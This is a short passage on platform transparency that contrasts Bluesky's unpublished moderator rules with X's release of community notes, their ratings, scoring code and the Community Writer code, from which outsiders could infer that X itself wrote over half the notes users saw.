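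Publication has to cover the details that affect decisions, as the missing rules for Bluesky's moderators show. X does better, releasing the notes, their ratings and the scoring code. The code for Community Writer also lists the accounts that X has used to run it. Outsiders could therefore work out that X itself was writing more than half of the notes its users saw.
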